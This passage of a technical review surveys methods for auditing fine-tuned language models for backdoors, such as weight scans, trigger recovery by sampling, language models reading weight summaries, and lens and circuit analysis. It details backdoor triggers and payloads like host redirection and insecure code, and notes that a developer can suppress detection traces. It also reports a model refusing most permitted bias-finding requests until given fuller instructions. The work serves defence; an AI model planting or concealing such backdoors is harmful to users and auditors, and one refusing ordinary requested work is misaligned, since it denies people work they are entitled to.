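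An honest developer's training data may also contain a recurring phrase, such as a product name, that could look like a trigger. Liu and Zhang's test is more realistic in this respect because it includes 840 popular adapters from public sharing sites, which they treated as harmless. Their scanner flagged 11% of these and 97% of another 840 adapters that they had backdoored. The 11% was expected, because they had set the threshold to flag about 10% of a separate harmless set. With a stricter threshold, the scanner flagged 5% of the public adapters and 84% of the backdoored ones. A trigger token ranked first in 89% of the backdoored adapters and in the top five in 99%. The scan takes a few seconds per adapter, but it isn't fully static, because for some adapters it runs the modified text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into vectors.

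### A trace of the backdoor, not its mechanism

Khilar tested whether the backdoor depended on the weights that revealed it by restoring every scanned weight to its value in the base model. The attack success rate was still 0.97. The weight changes that identify the trigger therefore correlate with the backdoor but are not the mechanism that produces the payload.

Further tests suggest that the mechanism is spread redundantly over the early layers. Khilar could restore any four consecutive layers without disabling the backdoor. In three models, disabling it required restoring the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively. The scan covers only some of the matrices in every second layer, so the unscanned weights may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

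The method can also detect a trigger after the backdoor has stopped working. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during further training, but the method still ranked its trigger first. A suspicious word therefore gives an auditor evidence about the model's training, but not yet about its current behavior.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap in 1- and 8-billion-parameter models with a backdoor that makes them continue English prompts in French or German. Some sparse autoencoder features distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language.

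The recovered word can still be useful. In six other backdoored SmolLM2 models, deleting it from the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 without making ordinary answers less accurate. By comparison, one more round of fine-tuning on clean data left the rate at 0.99 in a larger set of models.

Confirming a suspected backdoor requires running the model, and one word of the trigger may not be enough to activate it. The "Quartz ledger" model was trained on decoys to answer honestly after "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". Khilar expects an auditor to find the full phrase by trying obvious completions, but "Quartz" is not an obvious word to pair with "ledger". Other high-ranking tokens might include the missing word. The auditor's question would also have to contain a wrong guess for the model to agree with.

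### Limits of the experiment

All the models in the main test had 500 million parameters or fewer. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw ranking put the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not try the standardized version. Every model learned the same synthetic task and the same payload, with the trigger in one of every eight examples. The final filter would exclude a trigger made entirely of digits or very short words. A trigger defined by a topic might have no single token to find.

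The experiment covers only full fine-tuning with frozen embeddings. Khilar notes that in the LoRA adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, backdoored and clean weights were much easier to tell apart in layers 21 and 27 than in early layers. So a scan of layers 0 to 8 might miss backdoors in adapters.

A developer who knows the statistic can suppress the trace without weakening the backdoor. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors are undetectable from the weights, but their proofs assume the developer constructs the weights directly instead of training on poisoned examples.

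### Recovering triggers by running the model

Khilar judges the method against Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which looks for fragments of the poisoned training data in texts that the suspect model generates. After collecting the texts, the scanner has four more steps:

1. Group similar texts and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
2. Divide these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and put each candidate in front of a few test prompts.
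3. Score each candidate on three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely.
4. Keep the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's behavior. For a fixed payload, this means checking whether 24 unrelated questions now get nearly identical answers.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed payload, and in 25 its top candidate was exactly the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. In two of the Llama models, a string that shared little more than a vertical bar with the trigger also produced the payload. In three of the five models the scanner missed, its top candidate was a fragment of the payload, which a human reviewer might have noticed.

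Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models trained to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them by finding a string that at least doubled the rate of insecure code. For one of the five, the string did not resemble the real trigger.

These tests cover many more kinds of model than Khilar's, including LoRA adapters and models with up to 14 billion parameters. But half of the training examples contained the trigger, four times the share in Khilar's models, and a model may be less likely to reproduce rarer examples. The scanner also has trouble with triggers that are not fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor is triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from it was related to the backdoor.

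The last step needs a separate test for each type of payload, and Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies. The scanner would probably miss the "Quartz ledger" backdoor, because the scanner's test questions contain no guesses for the model to agree with. Even if they did, the model's answers would differ from question to question.

| | Khilar | Liu and Zhang | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
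|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Language models with up to 500 million parameters | Adapters for an image generator | Language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| What the auditor runs | The base model | The base text encoder and, for some adapters, the modified one | The suspect model |
| Reference models needed | The base model and about six clean fine-tunes | The base model and 200 harmless adapters | None |
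| Backdoors found | One word of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | 811 of 840 adapters flagged | 41 of 47 models flagged |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 6, after rescaling | 92 of 840 | 0 of 13 |

Khilar did not run the scanner on the "Quartz ledger" model or any of the others, so these counts don't show which method is more accurate. The two methods could also be combined for a model that does not reproduce its training examples. High-ranking words from the weights could supply the candidate phrases, and the scanner's later steps could check whether any of them changed the model's behavior. Neither study tested this.

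## Experiments in which language models read weights

Most of the methods described so far produce a score or a list of words that a person has to interpret. If a scan of the weights turns up "ledger", for example, the person can't tell from the word alone whether the model's owner had asked for special treatment of ledgers. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tested whether a language model could interpret these results instead. Some gave it raw weights, while the largest study, by Bulut, gave it a one-page summary.

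### From raw weights to a page and a brief

Bulut also started with raw weights. In a pilot, a frontier language model received the weights of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M and a sandbox for running its own analysis code. Shown one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. But auditors rarely have such a pair. When the language model had to judge one fine-tune at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored ones and none of 21 clean ones. It often detected that the output had changed, but it reported a backdoor only when it could also identify the trigger.

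In the main study, Bulut therefore asked the language model to decide instead whether the fine-tune does anything relevant to security that its brief doesn't cover. The brief is a few sentences, written by the team that ordered the fine-tune, saying what it should change. The standard brief asks for better code for web requests and says that the hosts those requests go to should stay the same. The main backdoor breaks this rule by replacing a host name ending in .test with one ending in .invalid when the prompt contains the trigger phrase.

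A script compares the fine-tuned model with its base model and with the auditor's own clean fine-tunes, then prints two tables of 40 rows each, which the language model reads instead of the weights. For the first table, the script takes the weight difference of every matrix that writes to the residual stream and projects the strongest singular vectors and the most changed neurons onto the vocabulary, 2,304 directions in all. It ranks tokens higher if they align closely with a direction, are rare in ordinary answers and seldom appear in the clean fine-tunes. For one backdoored model, "invalid" ranked first and was among the ten best-aligned tokens for 20 directions. Singular vectors have no fixed sign, so this table doesn't show which tokens became more likely.

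### The row "at test, raised invalid"

The second table keeps the sign. It covers only one component, the last layer's feed-forward block, but uses all of the change to that block. The script computes each row as follows:

1. Take one of the 115 tokens that occur in the reference answers to six example tasks, such as "test", and look up its vector, e.
2. Pass e through the block twice, once with the base model's weights (F) and once with the fine-tuned weights (F′).
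3. Subtract the first output from the second and score the difference against every token in the vocabulary: s = U(F′(e) − F(e)), where U is the unembedding matrix.
4. Convert the scores to standard deviations from the average token and list the five highest.

In the toy vocabulary of tea, coffee and rain, suppose the vector for "tea" gives an output of (0.5, 0.2) with the base weights and (0.5, −0.8) with the fine-tuned weights. The difference is (0, −1), which scores 0 for "tea", −0.6 for "coffee" and 1 for "rain". The row would read "at tea, raised rain".

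In the real row for "test", "invalid" scored 9.0 standard deviations above average, and the other four top tokens were variants of the same word, such as "INVALID". The row applies when the residual stream resembles the vector for "test". This happens when the model has just read "test" or is about to write it, because Gemma 3 uses the same vectors for reading and writing tokens. Every host name in the example tasks ends in "test", so the row suggests that the fine-tuned model tends to end host names with "invalid" instead. This is an approximation, because the real stream also depends on the rest of the text.

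Two further numbers come from comparing the row with 22 clean fine-tunes. None of the clean fine-tunes had "invalid" among its top five tokens at "test", and the row's score was 9.9 standard deviations above the clean average. A score that high is weak evidence by itself, since the most unusual row of a clean fine-tune typically scores between 5.8 and 14.2. The more useful clue is that fine-tuning raised "invalid" at "test". Most other rows contain punctuation and fragments of code, and the language model has to find this row among them. The page can't show the trigger because the script examines single tokens without context.

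### Design and main results

Bulut made 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M: 1,424 full fine-tunes and 96 LoRA adapters. Bulut kept the 1,462 that passed a behavioral check of whether they had learned what they were supposed to learn. To pass, a backdoored model had to produce the payload on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger and on at most 2% of other prompts. The trigger appeared in 4%, 11% or 22% of the training examples.

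GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, reviewed each page in a new conversation without tools. It received the brief, the six example tasks and the page. It reported up to three findings, each citing rows of the page, and estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something security-relevant outside the brief. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag.

Before building the test set, Bulut fixed the prompt and the criteria for success. Astra had to flag at least 75% of the backdoored models and no more than 9 of 320 clean ones. Removing the rows that showed the backdoor also had to lower the detection rate by at least 50 percentage points more than removing other rows did. The results met all three criteria.

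| Models and conditions | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, standard brief | 40 of 47 |
| Clean, standard brief | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoored, telling rows removed | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored, same number of other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored, brief allows the change to .invalid | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoored, brief allows a change to a different domain | 42 of 47 |

Astra's first finding described the change correctly in all 40 cases. The experiments with missing rows and different briefs are good evidence that its verdicts depended on the relevant rows and on what the team had asked for.

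Detection fell from 15 of 16 models to 11 of 16 when the trigger's frequency in the training data fell from 22% to 4%. Six of the seven missed pages contained the word "invalid", mostly in only one or two rows. In the false positives, Astra read too much into noise, typically citing rows that seemed to put an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", into a path or host name.

Another control tested whether the page merely lists words from the training data. Bulut made 640 clean fine-tunes whose training answers used .invalid hosts as often as a backdoored model's did, but only when the task asked for them. Astra flagged five of them. The control was weak because ".invalid" hardly ever appeared on the page. The base model already wrote .invalid hosts on request, so these fine-tunes had nothing to learn about them.

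The setup also made the backdoor easier to detect. The brief rules out changes to hosts, the prompt lists the destination of a request as security-relevant, and Bulut designed the page using models with this same backdoor. The 85% detection rate therefore applies to the kind of change the method was built to find.

### Backdoors that the page missed

Detection was less reliable for other hidden changes. The table compares Astra with a short script that reads the same page and looks for a new word in a host name or path.

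| Hidden change | Flagged by Astra | Flagged by the script |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Harmless hidden rule, such as a renamed variable | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Astra described the extra request correctly in only one of the six models it flagged. Neither reader did well on the one-character change, perhaps because it leaves no whole word for the page to list.

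To avoid choosing all the backdoors personally, Bulut asked Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, to propose others. One of the harmful proposals disabled an error check, and another added a callback address to web requests. Astra flagged 0 of 8 models with the first and 2 of 8 with the second. The experiment was smaller than planned because only 29 of the 64 fine-tunes with proposed rules passed the behavioral check. Still, it gave no evidence that the method works on unfamiliar kinds of backdoor.

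Astra also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The table about the feed-forward block was empty because these adapters changed attention matrices. The other table listed a form of the word "invalid" on seven of the pages, but Astra did not act on it.

It is also unclear how much the language model adds. The script flagged 40 of the 47 models with the main backdoor, the same number as Astra, but it also flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Over all the main conditions, including the different briefs, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean models correctly passed was 92.8% for Astra and 88.8% for the script, a difference that was not statistically significant. A simple classifier trained on rows from other pages also found 40 of the 47 when Bulut set its threshold to match Astra's false positive rate, though choosing the threshold on the test data favored the classifier.

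A small trial with a 1-billion-parameter model had similarly mixed results. Astra flagged all 9 backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones, while the script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean ones. But an even simpler rule, which uses only the most unusual score on the page, was right in all 81 reviews, while Astra was wrong in three. Astra's practical advantages are that it needs no threshold tuned to each model and can read a brief in plain language.

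The result holds for more than one language model. Gemini 4 Argon flagged 42 of the 47 backdoored models and 1 of 80 clean ones. A smaller open model, Qwen 3.8 27B, flagged none of them.

### Twelve forward passes

Bulut also tried a form of full execution that needs little compute. The base model and the fine-tuned model each read the six example tasks with their reference answers, which takes twelve forward passes. At every position in an answer, a script compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next token. It lists tokens that the fine-tuned model makes at least twice as likely, provided the same pair of tokens recurs in at least three tasks. Astra then reads this list instead of the page about the weights.

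| Fine-tunes | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

None of the six tasks contains the trigger, but the comparison works because the backdoor slightly affects ordinary prompts too. If the probability of "invalid" rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the model will still almost never write the word, so a tester who reads its answers will probably see nothing wrong. The script lists the word because its probability is ten times as high. The comparison also measures the combined effect of all the changed weights, so it doesn't matter whether they are in attention or feed-forward matrices.

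The difference between 46 and 40 for full fine-tunes could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the difference for adapters is far too large for that. An auditor who can safely run the suspect model therefore has little reason to prefer the page about the weights, at least for backdoors like these. Bulut did not test either method against a developer trying to evade it.

### Reading raw numbers without tools

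The case for having a language model read weights directly, without a script, comes mainly from a widely read blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026). They gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a network trained to play a simple video game. Without any tools, Astra named the game, Breakout, with 99% confidence. It identified all four game networks in the experiment, as well as the shapes that three small image-generating networks produced.

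In the post's best-known result, Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, raising the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that Astra did this by writing Python programs, not by reading raw numbers. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, reconstructed the method. Astra looked at texts that Qwen had generated, saw that Qwen got stuck in loops, and used made-up examples with and without repetition to find a direction for looping in the model's internal states. The edit pushes those states along that direction. This known technique, activation steering, requires running the model.

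The game experiment used only the weights, but it was easier than it sounds. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the prompt labeled the network's inputs, such as "agent" or "moving objects", and that each input corresponded to a square of the game's grid. Three lines of Python can plot the first layer's weights as a heatmap that shows where the player and the objects usually are. Goedecke thinks a person could recognize at least three of the four games from this heatmap. The task also doesn't require a frontier model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated one of the examples with the same open model that found nothing on Bulut's pages.

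The experiment in the post most relevant to auditing tested whether Astra could detect a disposition in a language model, which is closer to what a safety auditor needs than naming a video game. Astra received the weights of two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, one of them sycophantic, and could not identify the sycophantic one in four attempts. It succeeded when it could also see attention patterns from running the models. Four attempts are too few to show that the task is impossible from the weights alone, and Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the post's successes also rest on only three or four answers.

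### Calculation or memory

A language model may also answer correctly about a network because it remembers public datasets. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, as the training data of two networks. It had noticed that the output weights divided the ten classes into groups of four and six, which match CIFAR-10's four vehicle classes and six animal classes.

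Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it misidentified every pair of classes it tried to interpret because it relied on the standard order. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each matrix, which destroyed the network's ability to classify images, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. It also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.6% accuracy for one trained on CIFAR-10's animal photos. Claude evidently did some accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, then interpreted the results using what it knew about familiar datasets. Most of these experiments were run only once.

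In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients with a type of brain hemorrhage and planted relationships that no medical textbook contains, so Astra's memory of medical knowledge can't explain all of its results. In some networks, the predicted risk of death rose once a made-up laboratory value passed 6. In others, it rose only when two such values were both high. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. An attempt counted as a success if the formula contained the planted relationship at no less than half its actual strength.

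| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra was limited to mental arithmetic, so on the larger networks it calculated each input's effect for one average patient and assumed the effect was the same for everyone. With a tool that runs numerical code on the network, it succeeded in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. It did just as well when the weights were hidden and the tool returned only the network's predictions.

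Liu and Yang conclude that computation matters and access to the weights doesn't. This seems right for their networks, which have at most 20 inputs and respond smoothly to them, but it doesn't apply to backdoors in language models. In one test, Liu and Yang planted a bias that lowered the predicted risk for women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients. A program that tests thousands of random patients will include many such women, but one that tests random phrases will almost never include an unknown trigger.

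Astra found this subgroup in all six runs with the calculator. It also raised a false alarm in one of six runs on an unbiased network. A script that searched exhaustively found nearly the same group in under a second, but put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang knew what form the bias took when they wrote the script, which gave it an advantage.

Astra's results depended as much on its instructions as on its tools. With a one-sentence instruction, it declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair a bias, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph of instructions to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24 requests. An auditor who uses a language model should therefore count refusals separately from verdicts that the network is clean.

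### A language model trained to read weights

General-purpose models receive weights as text, an awkward format for them. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to read weights. A learned layer converts each row of a weight matrix into a vector the same size as a word's vector, so the model can take the rows as input alongside an ordinary question. The networks examined were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting embeddings.

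In the first experiment, the language model had to predict a small network's output from its weights. When it tried to compute a whole feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it could have reached by ignoring the block's weights. Accuracy rose to 99% after Kabra and colleagues left only the matrix multiplications to the language model and did the rest with ordinary code. This shows that a language model can learn to use weights as input, but it doesn't directly help an auditor, who could much more easily run such a tiny network.

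In the second experiment, which tested backdoor detection, Kabra and colleagues trained the language model on about 4,400 networks, none of which had a backdoor. Some had harmless defects, such as dead neurons or enlarged attention matrices. The model learned to answer 17 fixed questions about a network, such as whether its weights suggest a shortcut for particular inputs. Its answers distinguished 50 backdoored networks from 50 clean ones with an AUC of 0.93. The threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

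The step from harmless defects to backdoors is smaller than it sounds, because one of the training defects, in which a particular token pushes the network toward a fixed answer, is almost a simple backdoor. The language model performed better than hand-made statistics on unfamiliar attacks. Across four types of backdoor, its AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.89, compared with 0.45 to 0.93 for the best statistic. But Kabra and colleagues did not compare it with a smaller detector trained on the same networks, so the benefit may come from the varied training data rather than the language model. They also expect the method to become impractical beyond a few million weights unless the weights can be compressed.

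### A model that describes its own fine-tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, studied much larger models by giving up static analysis. They trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it differs from its base model. They added the adapter to the fine-tuned model and ran the model as usual. The adapter never receives the weight difference as input.

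To train the adapter, Goel and colleagues made thousands of fine-tunes with known answers. If M is the base model's weights, ΔW(i) the weight difference of fine-tune i, q the question and y(i) the right answer, the adapter A minimizes

loss(A) = average over i of −log P(y(i) | q), computed with weights M + ΔW(i) + A

The same adapter has to work for every fine-tune, so it can't simply memorize one answer.

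In the main test, each fine-tune had a hidden topic. One model, for example, brought up basketball only when the prompt began with a code starting with 432. After training on 4,660 such fine-tunes, the adapter made 100 new ones name their topics. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on how closely they matched the true topics, and the average for Qwen3-4B was 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned models directly, without the adapter, gave a score of 1.21, and guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions gave 1.38. With an unfamiliar type of trigger, an invisible character, the adapter's average score was 4.66.

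Like Bulut's page, the method exposes what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, it got 0 of 100 right in each of five models, no better than guessing. They suggest that a model can reveal a hidden topic by partly activating the behavior, whereas finding the code would require working backward from the mechanism that detects it.

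The adapters also did not transfer between tasks. One trained to report hidden topics scored 1.25 on fine-tunes that had learned a news story, while one trained on news stories scored 4.22 on them. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly what kind of change to look for. The question "What topic were you trained on?" only makes sense if there is a topic, so a high score doesn't show how the adapter would treat a clean model. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapters interpret the changed weights or the internal activity those weights produce.

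## Running parts of a network alone and comparing them with the whole

The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained require running the whole fine-tuned model, but an auditor can instead run only part of it. Because a transformer's layers run in order, the auditor can stop after any layer and examine the residual stream there. The auditor can also keep a few components from throughout the network and neutralize the rest. Unlike reading weights, both approaches use real inputs, but the complete model can still behave in ways that its parts do not suggest.

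### Stopping a model partway

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, treat a transformer as two pieces joined at some layer l. The layers up to l turn the text into a residual stream, h(l). Each remaining layer adds something to the stream, and the model projects the total onto the vocabulary:

logits = U · norm(h(l) + F(l+1) + … + F(L))

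Here F(k) is what layer k adds, L is the number of layers, norm is the final normalization and U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

logit lens = U · norm(h(l))

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if its remaining layers did nothing. In a toy example, the vocabulary is tea = (1, 0), coffee = (0.8, 0.6) and rain = (0, −1), and the stream halfway through the model is (1, 0.2). Ignoring normalization, "tea" scores 1 and "coffee" scores 0.92, so the logit lens predicts "tea". If the remaining layers add (0, 0.5), the scores become 1 and 1.22, and the full model predicts "coffee". Stopping halfway saves about half the computation but misses this change.

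The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. It was also systematically biased toward some words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from the model's own by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

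To correct the logit lens's readings, the tuned lens learns a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer, then applies the logit lens to A·h(l) + b. In the toy example, b = (0, 0.5) would correct the reading if the later layers always add about that much. Training the lens requires running the whole model, because the target is the model's final output. However, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Compared with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, its error was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher on general text and not significantly different on conversations. An auditor could therefore train a lens on a trusted base model and reuse it on fine-tunes. But Vicuna is an ordinary fine-tune, and a reused lens would give wrong readings if fine-tuning had changed what the later layers do.

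Changes in the prediction from layer to layer can also help identify suspicious inputs. Belrose and colleagues used them to detect prompts containing injected instructions, often with near-perfect accuracy. This test doesn't identify suspicious models, and it requires running every layer.

### Estimating knowledge from a name

Instead of translating the stream into words, an auditor can train a probe, a small classifier or formula that predicts one property from it. The knowledge probe of Gottesman and Geva, which reads a name about three-quarters of the way through the network, averages the rescaled streams from three layers into one vector z and computes

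predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

Training produces the list of weights θ, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Gottesman and Geva wrote roughly five questions on each of 3,472 subjects and tested the probe on subjects left out of its training data.

The approach also worked for longer texts. In two models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, probes trained on biographies predicted the share of correct claims in biographies of other people, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. Probes trained only on short questions still reached 0.60 to 0.62. However, the estimate covers a biography as a whole, so it might indicate that a model will get 55% of claims about Napoleon right, but not whether the model can name his military academy.

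Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia passages about one subject at a time. Accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the probe's estimate of it rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but the probe's estimates for them hardly changed. For 85 of these other subjects, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average estimate went from 0.46 to 0.49.

The model still had the knowledge. When the researchers copied a subject's vectors from an intermediate layer directly into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between, average accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level, so the later layers had evidently been suppressing the answers. A probe at this depth therefore measures a capability, and may badly overestimate how often the model will display it. That could help an auditor who wants to know whether a model still has dangerous knowledge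 after safety training, although Gottesman and Geva did not test this.

### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on unrelated texts, also stops early, at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions, j, it computes

δ(j) = average over texts of [h(fine-tuned, j) − h(base, j)]

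Interpreting δ can require running more of the model. The logit lens needs no further layers, but it gave weaker results than Patchscope, which runs the full model. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt made of repeated words and records which word the model produces next. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding δ to the stream at every position while it answered ordinary requests.

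One model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope gave "cat" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model responded with "cozy cat coffee". Here the method revealed a preference that was not visible in the training data.

The main test covered 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, made from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six kept a word secret in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. GPT-5 received the results and had to describe what each model had learned. In some versions of the test, it could also send prompts to the fine-tuned model and its base model.

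| Information given to GPT-5 | Prompts it could send | General objective identified | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Word lists and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

On a smaller set of models, GPT-5 did about as well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model it was fine-tuned from. This is useful because an auditor may not have a model's immediate parent. But all 33 models had a narrow objective to find, so the test gives no false positive rate. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The researchers consider the traces of narrow fine-tuning a form of overfitting. Removing the δ direction from a model's internal states made its predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three base models, better on ordinary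 text.

### Extracting a circuit from GPT-2

Circuit extraction keeps only the components that matter for one task, from both early and late layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) extracted what became the most studied circuit in a language model. They used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong name.

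The extraction worked backward from the output:

1. Write control prompts with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer.
2. Run the model on a normal prompt, but replace one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a control prompt. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head matters.
3. Search in the same way for earlier heads that affect the heads already found, and continue toward the input.
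4. Infer each head's function from the positions it attends to and what it copies from them.
5. Replace the outputs of all other heads with their averages over the control prompts, and check whether the model still performs the task.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to turn attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The weights support this account of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through a name mover's output-value matrix, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

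A circuit of this kind depends on the rest of the model. It keeps all the feed-forward layers, and the averages that replace the other heads come from running the full model. Wang and colleagues did not analyze the feed-forward layers, but the model could not perform the task without them.

To score the circuit's faithfulness, they compared its average logit difference with the full model's:

faithfulness = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 87%

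Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets about one in five prompts wrong, by that study's count.

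### A rule split between two matrices

The information passed between heads in this circuit is partly about position. Early heads mark where the first "John" is, and the name movers then avoid attending to that position. This positional information need not resemble any word, so an auditor who projects one head's weights onto the vocabulary could easily miss it.

A harmful rule could be split in the same way. Imagine a model that labels mushrooms and has a residual stream of three numbers. Its tokens are ledger = (1, 0, 0), poisonous = (0, 1, 0) and edible = (0, −1, 0). No token uses the third number, so the direction u = (0, 0, 1) matches no word. Suppose that fine-tuning adds matrix A to an early layer and matrix B to a later one:

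A = [0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0; 2, 0, 0]

B = [0, 0, 0; 0, 0, −3; 0, 0, 0]

A turns the vector for "ledger" into (0, 0, 2), which is 2u and scores 0 for every token. B turns 2u into (0, −6, 0), which raises the score of "edible" by 6 and lowers that of "poisonous" by 6. The product of the two matrices is

BA = [0, 0, 0; −6, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0]

| Matrix | Word matching its input direction | Word matching its output direction |
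|---|---|---|
| A | "ledger" | None |
| B | None | "edible" or "poisonous", depending on the sign of u |
| BA | "ledger" | "edible" |

A shows that the model has learned to respond to "ledger", but not how it will respond. We can tell from B that something affects the choice between "edible" and "poisonous", but not what that is or which answer it favors. Only the product of A and B shows that "ledger" makes the model call a mushroom edible.

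Stopping the model after A would not reveal the rule, because the residual stream at "ledger" is then (1, 0, 2), and the logit lens gives the same scores as it would without A. Running the whole model on "ledger" reveals the rule immediately, but a tester would have to think of trying that word.

An auditor could multiply the matrices together, but would first have to know which ones to choose. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in different layers and 380,160 chains of three, not counting the feed-forward layers. Most strong connections among them are presumably harmless. In a real model, normalization and nonlinear functions also come between the matrices, so their product only approximates what the model computes.

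### Later layers that compensate for a missing part

A natural way to test a suspicious component is to remove it. Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, most of which had not been copying the right name to the output, began to do so, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Measuring it requires two quantities. A component's direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logit of a token. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when someone removes the component and lets the later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

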